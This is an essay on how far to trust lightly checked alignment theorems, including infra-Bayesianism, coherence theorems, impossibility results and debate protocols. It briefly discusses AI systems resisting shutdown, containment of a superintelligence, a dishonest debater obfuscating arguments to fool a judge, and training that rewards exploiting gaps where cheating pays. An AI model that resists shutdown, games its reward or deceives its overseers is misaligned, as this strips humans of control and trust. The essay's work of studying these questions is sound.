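# How much weight to place on alignment theorems that few people have independently checked

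## What counts as an alignment theorem and as an independent check

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what their designers and users want. Most of the work is experimental: researchers train a model, test it and look inside it. A smaller part is mathematical. Researchers describe an idealised agent or training procedure precisely enough to prove things about it, and hope that real systems will be close enough to the ideal for the results to apply to them. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) sets out the argument for this work, which is that some failures may appear only at a scale where nobody could react in time, so good test results beforehand are not enough. adamShimi thought nearly all alignment researchers accept this, but that a major source of disagreement is whether the missing assurance has to come from mathematics, because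 some doubt that suitable theorems exist.

Many existing alignment theorems have had very few readers. Anyone who plans to rely on one has to ask exactly what its authors proved and who else has worked through the proof.

A theorem is a claim that whenever certain conditions hold, something else follows. For example, if the number of pupils in a class is divisible by 4, the class can split into two teams of equal size. The part after "if" is the assumption and the rest is the conclusion. A proof leads from the assumption to the conclusion through steps that a reader can verify one by one. In this example, the number of pupils is 4 times some whole number k, so each team can have 2k pupils. This proof covers every such class, including classes nobody has ever counted, which no number of successful trials could do. A counterexample is a case that meets the assumption but violates the conclusion,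 and a single one is enough to refute a claim. A class of six, for instance, refutes the claim that any class with an even number of pupils can split into four equal teams.

An alignment theorem is a theorem that someone uses to support a claim about real AI systems. The theorem statement is the exact mathematical claim, with all its assumptions, and the interpretation is the claim about real systems. Proving the theorem statement doesn't prove the interpretation, which always needs a further argument, usually an informal one.

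### Three theories

Natural latents are a proposal about which concepts different minds will share. A latent is a hidden quantity used in a model to explain observations. It is "natural" if each part of the observed system reveals it and if it accounts for everything the parts have in common. The standard example, from Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025), is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about one chunk by studying another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under stated conditions, natural latents are exactly the ones an agent can be sure of recovering from another agent's model. This result is relevant to translating between human concepts and an AI's.

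Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel (who writes as "Diffractor"), is a theory of learning and decision for agents whose world is too complicated to model fully. A standard Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can work with a partial description, such as "every other bit is 0". The agent represents this description by the set of all probability distributions that fit it, then picks the course of action with the best worst case over that set.

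AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's false steps. The theorems about debate come from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They concern which questions the judge can answer correctly when both debaters play as well as possible.

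### Four failures

A theorem fails most plainly when its statement is false, like the claim about four teams. In 2025, the resampling theorem, a result about natural latents, turned out to be false. A later section discusses it.

A statement can also be true even though its proof is wrong. Suppose the teacher argues that numbers divisible by 4 always end in 4 or 8, and that numbers ending in 4 or 8 are even. The first step is wrong (12 and 20 are divisible by 4), but the class still splits into two equal teams. The error doesn't harm someone who needs only the conclusion, but until somebody repairs the proof, nobody can tell this case from the previous one.

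A theorem can be true and properly proved but not support its interpretation. The teacher who infers from equal numbers that the match will be fair makes this mistake, because teams of equal size can differ in strength. Infra-Bayesianism provides a real example of a short summary that is much stronger than the result it describes. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kosoy told the host, Filan, that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes" of a certain family, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of what the agent will do. In the same answer she narrowed this to a very large class of them. Later she gave the conditions: the agent plays the game repeatedly, its initial hypotheses include a suitable one, and nothing that happens to it depends on what it would do in a situation of probability zero. One well-known puzzle in the family, a version of Newcomb's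 problem in which the agent can see into the boxes before choosing, breaks the last condition. Kosoy knew of ways round this but described them as a little hacky. She was open about these limits, but a listener who remembered only the opening phrase would be relying on something nobody had proved.

The remaining failure is that the theorem's assumptions do not hold for real systems. Infra-Bayesianism was developed in response to a failure of this kind. As Kosoy explained to Filan, classical theorems guarantee that a Bayesian agent's predictions will converge on what actually happens if the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent started with. Nobody disputes the proofs, but an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete description of it. Brittany Gelb makes the related point in a 2025 introduction to the subject, *What is Inadequate about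 Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, that no agent can treat every environment as possible. When Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), searched the literature for results without the assumption, the best they found for Bayesian prediction required a different one, ergodicity, which means roughly that the world settles into a fixed statistical pattern. Kosoy commented that the physical universe will not do this until its heat death.

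### Levels of checking

An independent check is an examination of a statement and its proof by someone other than the authors, detailed enough that it could have found an error. The last condition is the demanding one. A reader who would have nodded along whether or not the proof was sound has supplied no evidence about it. What each kind of checker can catch follows, roughly, from what that checker does:

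| Level | What happens | False statement | Broken proof | Unsupported interpretation | Unrealistic assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author only | The authors reread their own work | Sometimes | Sometimes | Seldom | Seldom |
| Casual reading | An outsider reads the definitions and main results and takes the proofs on trust | If there is an easy counterexample | Seldom | Often | Often |
| Line-by-line reading | An outsider verifies every step | Usually | Usually | If the reader looks for it | If the reader looks for it |
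| Re-proof | An outsider proves the statement afresh | Nearly always | Not directly | If the outsider looks for it | If the outsider looks for it |
| Refereeing | Specialists whom an editor picks report on the manuscript | Depends on the referee | Depends on the referee | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Formalization | Someone writes the statement and proof in a language that a program can check | Yes, for the statement as written | Yes | No | No |

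The two right-hand columns do not improve down the table. A casual reader who knows how AI systems are built may be better placed to spot an unrealistic assumption than a specialist who spends a month on the lemmas (the smaller results that make up a long proof). So a theorem with a machine-checked proof may still be useless for its users' purpose, and a forum comment from somebody who skipped every proof may show why.

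Line-by-line reading catches false statements only indirectly. A proof of a false statement must contain a bad step, and a patient reader has a good chance of finding it. But the reader follows the author's argument, and is apt to accept "clearly" in the same places the author did. Re-proof avoids this because an outsider starts from only the statement. If the statement is false, the outsider will get stuck, and the place where the attempt fails often suggests a counterexample. The outsider may never notice a hole in the original proof, but the hole matters much less once a second proof exists.

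Refereeing is harder to classify because a referee may verify every line or skim, and readers of the published paper seldom learn which. Its distinctive advantage is that the authors do not choose the referee. Formalization fits the definition awkwardly because the author sometimes writes the formal version. The proof-checking program still checks the steps independently of the author, but it does not check whether the formal statement is the one people care about.

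Co-authorship does not count as an independent check, though it is better than nothing. In the infra-Bayesian work, Kosoy supplied nearly all the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote them up and expanded the proof sketches into proofs. Expanding someone else's sketch is a good way to find out that it does not work, but Appel's check was not independent, because both of them had their names on the result and wanted it to be true.

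### Why detailed checks are rare

The first obstacle to checking the infra-Bayesian proofs is notation. A checker has to learn what an infradistribution is, then an infrakernel, then an "sa-measure" (a rescaled probability distribution plus a number that tracks utility in branches of events that did not happen), and follow arguments about "Murphy", who picks the worst environment, and "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward. Diffractor and Vanessa warned at the outset that their sequence has the textbook problem of "a tower of novel concepts" and that nobody could read it in one sitting. In a later note, they described the notation as obsolete and sent newcomers elsewhere, but added that the sequence contains some results not covered anywhere else. Anyone who wants to verify those results must still learn the obsolete notation first.

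Few people are equipped to do this. adamShimi, who set out to explain the theory to others, reported that he did not know enough functional analysis or measure theory to follow every step unaided. He had to keep looking things up on Wikipedia, and even then he struggled. In *Infrabayesianism*, a message to an online community of category theorists, Rogers (2022) observed that AI safety has a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people can currently get into. The mathematicians who could get into them mostly work on other things and have no particular reason to switch.

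Potential checkers also have little to gain, because someone who spends a month confirming that a proof is correct ends up with nothing to publish. Explaining a theory is somewhat better rewarded. LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this work appears, indexes posts on the theory on its *Infra-Bayesianism* page, which includes a 2022 job offer for help in communicating it and a 2023 contest with a $500 prize for explaining it in the language of game theory. Good explanations enlarge the pool of possible checkers, but someone can explain a theory well without checking any of its lemmas.

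Finally, forum posts are not refereed. At least one or two strangers must read a manuscript before an academic journal publishes it, whereas a forum post goes up when its author decides it is ready. "Maybe it'll be a paper someday," Filan said of the infra-Bayesian posts at the end of his interview. Papers on parts of the theory followed in 2024 and 2025, but a paper on a preprint server has not necessarily been refereed either.

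### The infra-Bayesianism proof posts of 2020

The theory's foundations appeared on LessWrong in August 2020 as three main posts and five posts of proofs. LessWrong lists 62 comments on the introduction, 20 on the post on the basic mathematics, 7 on the post on decision theory, and none on the five proof posts. The longest proof post, "Proofs Section 2.2 (Isomorphism to Expectations)", is listed as a 46-minute read. The index has six more proof posts, from 2021 and 2025, that accompany later work on the theory, and none of them has any comments.

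The listed reading times also understate the work. The five proof posts add up to 153 minutes. The summary by adamShimi is listed at 28 minutes, but he advised anyone who wanted to follow it in detail to set aside between two hours and a whole afternoon. Scaling up his two-hour figure in proportion gives about eleven hours for the proof posts. That may be too low, since his summary leaves out most of the proofs.

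Readers may have checked the proofs without leaving a public record. Diffractor and Vanessa thank Alex Mennen for feedback on drafts, and they invited mathematically able readers to a group readthrough on a Discord server, where any corrections would not have appeared under the posts. adamShimi put his questions to them directly, and they answered all of them. A reader who checks a lemma and finds it correct also rarely writes in to say so. Nor do comments prove that anyone checked the proofs. One comment under the introduction is from somebody who was excited about the research and wanted a more polished write-up for a curriculum.

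Still, the silence is weak evidence that few outsiders have checked the proofs line by line. Proofs of this length nearly always contain slips and obscure passages, and if a dozen strangers had worked through them, one might expect at least one to have asked a question in public. The public record supports careful work by two authors, feedback on drafts and a partial reading by a diligent outsider, but it does not show that anyone outside the project verified all five posts. A funder or researcher can ask the authors for the name of anyone who read Section 2.2 line by line, and what that person found wrong with it. A list of errors found and repaired would be much better evidence than an assurance that several people have looked at the proofs.

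## Reading what the theorem states before judging its proof

Checking a long proof can take weeks, and that time is wasted if the theorem is true but doesn't support the conclusion people want to draw from it. So the first step is to read the theorem's statement. The reader writes it out with every assumption, including any contained in definitions, and writes the interpretation beside it. The reader then lists the additional claims needed to get from the statement to the interpretation, each of which needs its own defence.

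A dispute over the so-called coherence theorems, which concern expected utility, shows what can happen when people skip this step. An agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number representing how much the agent values it. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

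For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety claimed that there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, motivates this with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis. The page generalises that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering "must be executing dominated strategies". Writers inferred that advanced AI systems will be too competent to pursue dominated strategies, so they will maximize expected utility, and that such agents are likely to gather resources and resist shutdown.

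### What the cited theorems state

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post he signed as EJT, went through the theorems that people had cited and could not find the claim in any of them. These are the four most important:

| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion | Where completeness comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | The agent's preferences among lotteries are complete, transitive, independent and continuous | Some utility function represents the agent as maximizing expected utility | As an axiom |
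| Savage | Similar axioms, for choices where nobody has supplied the probabilities | The same, and the agent's probabilities also follow from its preferences | As an axiom |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and it bets on them | Someone can offer it bets that together guarantee a loss | Nowhere, but the conclusion concerns beliefs, not preferences |
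| Complete class | The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so every result has a numerical value | A policy escapes domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, all above zero | As a background assumption |

A lottery here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. Preferences are transitive if an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. They are independent if an agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a one-in-ten chance of tea to a one-in-ten chance of coffee, when both gambles have the same outcomes in the other nine cases. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble involving it, however small its probability. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem holds in both directions, so an agent that violates any of the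 four axioms is not an expected utility maximizer. Neither this theorem nor Savage's concerns domination or losses.

The complete class theorem comes closest to the claim. Suppose a stallholder must decide what to sell before knowing the weather. Ice cream earns 4 on a hot day and 1 on a cold one, soup earns 1 and 4, and sandwiches earn 2 either way. Tossing a coin between ice cream and soup dominates sandwiches, because it earns 2.5 on average whatever the weather. Sandwiches also fail to maximize expected earnings, whatever the probability of a hot day, because the better of ice cream and soup always averages at least 2.5. According to the theorem, any option with one of these defects also has the other.

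The stallholder, though, can put a number on every result and so compare any two. The proof depends on such complete preferences throughout, as Thornley explained to a critic. Without them, results have no numerical values, and a policy can't be represented as a point with one coordinate for each kind of weather. The proof uses a flat surface to separate those points, with the policies on offer on one side and the ones that would dominate the agent's choice on the other, and it derives the probabilities from the surface's slope.

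### An agent with incomplete preferences

Completeness is the assumption that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that has to act can still violate this assumption by having what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Improving one option slightly helps distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

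No utility function fits a person with a gap like that. Suppose they have no preference between the album and the egg, and none between the album and the egg with a one-dollar fee. A utility function would have to assign all three options the same utility, which would mean the person doesn't care whether they pay the fee. But they would rather not pay it.

The philosopher Ruth Chang described a sequence of trades that seems to leave such people worse off. Suppose one of them owns the egg. A dealer offers to swap it for the album, then offers to swap the album back for the egg for a one-dollar fee. Neither swap goes against a preference, so the person might accept both and end up with the egg and one dollar less. Philosophers call this kind of sequence a money pump.

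However, the person doesn't have to accept both offers. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. After giving up the egg, the person refuses the egg with the fee and keeps the album. They lose nothing and still have no preference between the album and the egg.

Thornley argues that this policy cannot force an agent to act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it plans ahead. Suppose the agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. An agent that plans ahead won't do this if B and C are both worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires the agent to choose C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have turned down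 A.

A commenter found a fault in the policy as Thornley first worded it. Suppose an agent turns down X for a promising gamble, loses, and then gets the chance to swap what it has left for something better, but slightly worse than X. It should accept, but the policy forbids this. Thornley agreed, and limited the policy to cases where the agent has not learned the result of any gamble since turning X down. With that repair, the owner of the egg is a counterexample to the claim, because no utility function represents them and yet they avoid dominated strategies.

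### Whether Thornley misread the claim

Several readers thought Thornley had refuted a claim that nobody meant to make. habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the title "just straightforwardly wrong", because the theorems exist and plainly bear on what it takes to act coherently. habryka compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem (a result about the limits of ranked voting) do not always hold. habryka also doubted that the writers Thornley quoted believed such a strong claim, since an AI could depart from maximizing expected utility in some trivial matter that never comes up.

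Thornley replied that he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent who is not an expected utility maximizer would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The owner of the egg is a counterexample to that claim too.

The critics have a point about the title, which invites readers to think that Thornley denies the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, but his quotations mostly support his argument. Omohundro claimed in 2007 to have shown that any agent without vulnerabilities has preferences that fit a utility function. Other writers added that the damaging situations might never arise, but that is a different qualification from saying that the agent's preferences must be complete. Any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some assumptions, which is fine if they are harmless, but specialists have never regarded completeness as harmless. *Constructive Decision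 Theory* (2009) traces the worry to Savage, who discussed in 1954 how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory.

### Whether completeness has a separate defence

A better reply to Thornley is to accept that the theorems assume completeness and argue for completeness on other grounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had done much to popularise the claim, tried this in the comments. He proposed that whenever an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent, having no preference, should not object. He wrote that adding this to the complete class theorem produces at least one coherence theorem. But this overlooks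 an excellent reason to refuse the swap. Although the owner of the egg has no preference between the album and the egg with the fee, accepting the swap would complete the pump.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, offers a more careful defence. He constructs a pump in which the agent's preferences require every step it takes, assuming that whether a choice is rational does not depend on options that are no longer available. An agent following Thornley's policy violates this principle because it keeps track of what it has turned down. Gustafsson asks whether that is rational, but for AI the question is whether a capable system would do it. Thornley sees no reason why it wouldn't, since the policy has no downside for the agent and protects it from every money pump for completeness.

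Other commenters argued that incompleteness would not last, because an agent that sticks to its past choices looks more and more, from outside, like one with complete preferences. Thornley accepted that a wide enough variety of past decisions would have this effect, but thought it might take a very long time or never happen. The question matters to him because he has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will not resist shutdown.

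Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, addresses both problems with a set of theorems. He proposes that an agent choose, from the plans it now finds acceptable, one that was not previously worse than another of them. He proves that agents following this rule avoid dominated plans, even under uncertainty. He also bounds how far preferences can become complete in practice for agents unaware of some options they will meet later. Their preferences cannot become complete at all if no new options appear, and otherwise can do so only up to a ceiling set by the number of mutually incomparable options. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that, under the rule, the agent just does all the completing at the start, when it picks its plan. Petersen replied, in effect, that if a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end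 up, but that does not mean it preferred hay.

Petersen's results are also forum theorems, so anyone who wants to build on them faces all the difficulties described in the previous section. But the case against the original claim relies only on the example of the egg, the album and the fee, which a reader can check in a few minutes.

An agent with incomplete preferences may also have to give up another principle that looks reasonable, though that is not the same as pursuing a dominated strategy. It seems obvious that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that this principle conflicts with independence for agents with incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley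 and Petersen, and reports that many decision theorists do not regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. Specialists have not settled whether it is one, but a claim that depends on the answer should at least mention the question.

### The rest of the list

Completeness is only one of the things missing between the complete class theorem and its interpretation. A reader has to add at least four claims:

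1. Advanced AI systems will have complete preferences.
2. Their preferences will be transitive.
3. They will avoid dominated strategies in practice.
4. Their utility functions will be of a kind that rules some behaviour out.

Someone who starts from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem must also assume independence and continuity. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined an argument of this form and concluded that it fails at several points. Unlike Thornley, he suspected that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model how AI systems behave, though he did not argue for this. He put more weight on continuity, for which nobody has a money pump. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. This agent is not certain to lose anything it cares about, though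 its behavior may be odd.

The case for transitivity is stronger than the case for completeness, but weaker than the taxi example suggests. Thornley pointed out that Gustafsson's money pump argument for transitivity assumes completeness. In the later discussion, Thornley conceded that a simpler money pump may work against agents that don't know which trades they will be offered, and said he had become less sure that advanced AI systems would know.

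Bales doubts that AI systems will avoid all exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition, and many decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular. Boards survive this, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit it. Would-be exploiters can also use fraud and force, which work just as well on an expected utility maximizer. Making preferences satisfy all the axioms also uses computing power and development effort that could go into something else.

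The fourth claim is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent is maximizing utility if it values a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, even though it looks like a typical victim of a money pump. Any behaviour fits some utility function of this sort, so we can't predict anything from "the system will maximize expected utility" until someone says what the utility function is about.

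This also answers Lucius, another of Thornley's critics, who argued that because decision theory treats agents as black boxes, an agent following Thornley's policy has complete preferences. One can describe the agent that way by letting its utility depend on its whole history of trades. But describing people this way makes the person with the taxis a maximizer too, which leaves no reason to expect a competent system to behave differently.

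### What survives

The theorems themselves still hold. An agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies does maximize expected utility, in the sense of the complete class theorem. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms and obtained a set of expected utilities rather than a single one. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, proved a small theorem whose limits are easy to see, since it covers only worlds without chance and values that depend only on the final state.

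Only an informal argument still supports the interpretation. Bales thinks that developers and competition will probably push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximizers, especially in situations the systems often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. This is plausible enough for a strategist to give it some weight, but it lacks the certainty of a theorem. Training may also push in this direction for reasons unrelated to money pumps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that developers collect preference data by making people choose between alternatives, with no option to call them incomparable. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still uses the older vocabulary, introducing the von Neumann-Morgenstern result as "the classical coherence theorem".

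More proof-checking would not have exposed the problem. The proofs of the classical theorems have been in textbooks for decades, and nobody in the dispute found a mistake in one. A specialist who re-proved all four theorems would have confirmed them without refuting the false claim. Formalization would not have helped either, because users of a proof assistant can assume completeness just as they can any other axiom. There is a similar gap between the good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics, and the slogan people draw from it.

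Omohundro's 2007 paper is a partial exception because it gives its own derivation of expected utility from the avoidance of vulnerabilities. Thornley found that the derivation ignores completeness and confuses having no cycles with being transitive. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, has preferences that contain no cycle but are not transitive. A reader checking the derivation line by line could have caught these errors. But many later writers relied on the classical theorems, and the only way to find their error was to compare what they cited the theorems for with what the theorems state. That takes an afternoon and is best done by someone who knows which assumptions the specialists distrust.

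## Impossibility results, guarantees and motivating sketches need different amounts of checking

Once a reader knows what a theorem states, how carefully to check its proof depends on how people use it. An impossibility result is a theorem that no method of a given kind can achieve a given goal, and people use it to decide what not to work on. A guarantee is a theorem that a method achieves a goal under stated conditions, and people use it to justify trusting the method. A motivating sketch is a result, often only partly proved, that people use to show that a line of research is promising.

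### Impossibility results

If an impossibility result is false, researchers give up on something that would have worked. A single working method would refute the result, but they may never find one because the people who could have found it are now working on something else.

A more common problem is that the result is true but covers only an idealised case. Every impossibility proof relies on some assumption that makes the goal impossible, and the goal may be achievable without it. So the most useful check is to find that assumption and ask whether it holds for real systems.

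Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that strict containment of a superintelligent system is infeasible. They assume that the system will contain a program that includes every program a universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can run. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and similar limits apply to most other questions about what arbitrary programs do. But programmers often prove that particular programs stop, so the impossibility result does not settle whether a developer could contain a single system designed to be easy to analyse.

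### Inferring preferences from behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines a proposal for teaching AI systems what people want. The system watches what a person does and infers their reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. But people make mistakes, so their behaviour also depends on what the paper calls a planner, which is everything that turns their rewards into actions, including their biases. The system has to infer both the planner and the rewards from the actions alone.

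Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the given behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs may like stairs and act on it, hate stairs and always choose what she likes least, or have no preferences and climb out of habit. Watching her for longer won't help, because the theorem holds even if the system already knows what she would do in every situation.

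A system that guesses the wrong reward function can do a lot of harm. The regret of a course of action is the gap between what it earns and the most that any could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' result that, whatever the system does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret possible. A reader can re-prove this in a minute. Suppose the best course of action earns 10, the worst earns -10, and the system's choice earns 4, so its regret is 6. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the course of action that was worst earns 10 and the system's choice earns -4, so its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to the gap between best and worst, here 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. The system can't determine from behaviour alone which of the two reward functions is right.

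Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simpler explanations, the usual way to avoid such results, doesn't help. If a planner and a reward function explain someone's behaviour, reversing both explains it equally well, and the reversed description is hardly any longer. The three explanations of the woman on the stairs are also about as simple as possible, since each needs little more than a description of what she does.

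A checker should spend most of their time on the claim about simplicity. The first theorem leaves no room for error, but how simple an explanation is depends on the computer language used to write it down. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the claim is false in some languages, since somebody could design one in which the true explanation is just the character 0. They make the claim only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. They also describe the two propositions behind it as semi-formal, so nobody could put them through a proof assistant as they stand. A reader has to judge, without a proof, whether the exceptions are contrived. They do look contrived, so the claim is probably safe to use.

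The impossibility result depends on allowing every possible planner. If the system may assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, it can reject the reversed explanation. That assumption is imperfect, because people also err in systematic ways. But Armstrong and Mindermann wanted researchers to look for such assumptions, which they call normative because observation can't supply them. They also say that existing methods can work well on many well-specified problems. A strategist who cites the paper to show that AI systems can't learn human values from behaviour would discourage the research it calls for.

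### The cost of reaching agreement

A more recent impossibility result is harder to check. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M tasks. For each task, the agents start with different beliefs and private information about the state of the world. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of how good things are for that task are within a small distance ε of each other. According to his Proposition 1, for some objectives and starting beliefs, any way of communicating requires a number of bits at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε). Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

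The proposition establishes only that hard cases exist. The first version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) built its hard case from separate tasks, in which the agents must estimate the sum of numbers they each hold privately. Nothing the agents learn about one task helps them with another. Human values are probably not like this. Someone who learns that a patient hates being lied to by her doctor can guess how she feels about being lied to by her accountant.

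Nayebi argues that his idealised setting makes the result stronger. His agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lose a message, so real agents can only do worse. He is right about the agents, but the objectives and starting beliefs are as unfavourable as he could make them, and real ones may be much more favourable.

The size of the bound also matters. For illustration, with two agents, 1,000 values and an ε of 0.01, and assuming the constant that the formula leaves out is 1, the bound is about 27,000 bits. That is a little over three kilobytes, or roughly a page of text. Developers already train language models on trillions of words. The proposition implies intractability only if M is enormous, and Nayebi points out that it could be if every state of a complicated world needed its own objective. Whether human values form such a long list of unrelated items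 is an empirical question that the proof doesn't address. Nayebi has replied to a related point that the bound applies whenever the agents communicate the bits, including during early training, which is true, although some bits are much easier to supply than others.

His Proposition 3 gives a larger bound, which also grows with the number of states. It covers only conversations in which no single bit can shift the odds by more than a fixed factor, and in which the agents first establish shared starting beliefs by satisfying a particular set of equations. Nayebi regards these conditions as natural, but the bound does not apply to a method that violates either one. He also proves that rational agents eventually agree, so his result concerns how much communication agreement requires and does not show that agreement is impossible.

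How carefully someone should check Nayebi's proof depends on what they plan to do with the result. He advises developers to agree on a short list of values and to concentrate oversight where mistakes would be most dangerous. This is good advice even if Proposition 1 is wrong, so a developer who only follows the advice needs to check very little. A funder who plans to stop supporting research on learning a wide range of values should first pay an outsider to re-prove the proposition. If the decision depends on the factor N², the outsider should check how the proof counts information that one agent relays for another.

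Some repairs to an impossibility result are harmless. If N² had to be corrected to N, for example, Nayebi's advice would stay the same. But a repair that adds an assumption can matter even if it changes only one line of the proof, because the theorem may no longer apply to the very method it had seemed to rule out.

### Guarantees and prover-estimator debate

People who trust a guarantee stop looking for the failures it excludes, so a mistake can go unnoticed until it does harm. Alignment guarantees need extra care because training reinforces whatever strategy gets the most reward. If a proof omits a case in which cheating gets more reward, the AI system may well learn to exploit it, even if random inputs would almost never hit that case.

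Researchers working on AI debate have deliberately adopted this standard. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* expresses the hope that debate protocols will play a role in training aligned AI similar to that of cryptographic protocols in building secure computer systems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers such a guarantee for a protocol intended to fix a flaw in earlier ones.

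In the earlier protocols, one debater breaks a hard question into easier ones and the other picks out the one that contains a mistake. They repeat this until the question is simple enough for a human to judge. A dishonest debater can exploit this procedure. Suppose the question is whether a number is prime, and the number is the product of two huge primes. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test tells both debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims is false. But nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number, so the honest debater can't tell which claim to attack. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after running into it in experiments with human debaters.

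In the new protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks the question down into claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. She earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses if she has it wrong. The stakes rise each round, and a human judges the last claim directly.

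Suppose exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor that would expose Alice. Bob can say that each interval has a 90% chance of being free of factors. If Alice picks an interval at random and always says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing from a claim that Bob could not refute.

The guarantee has two parts, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average reward close to zero if she always lies, using what the paper describes as an amount of computation comparable to hers. Completeness means that an honest Alice can earn a certain minimum reward against any Bob, however powerful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two to show that if Alice has settled on the strategy that earns her the most reward, given that Bob will respond well to it, she answers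 correctly with probability greater than 1 - 4ε, where ε is a tolerance in the assumptions. If ε is 0.01, she is right more than 96% of the time.

### What the debate guarantee assumes

Completeness requires Alice to know the correct answer to every claim that comes up, and her argument to be stable. In the paper's main theorem, stability means that if Bob's probabilities for her claims are each off by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than half of ε. If ε is 1% and an argument needs two claims, both true, Bob could rate each at just over 99%, which makes the probability that both hold about 98%. That is a change of nearly two percentage points, when stability allows less than half a point. An argument that needs any two out of three claims is stable enough, because the same errors change the probability of its conclusion by about 0.03 points.

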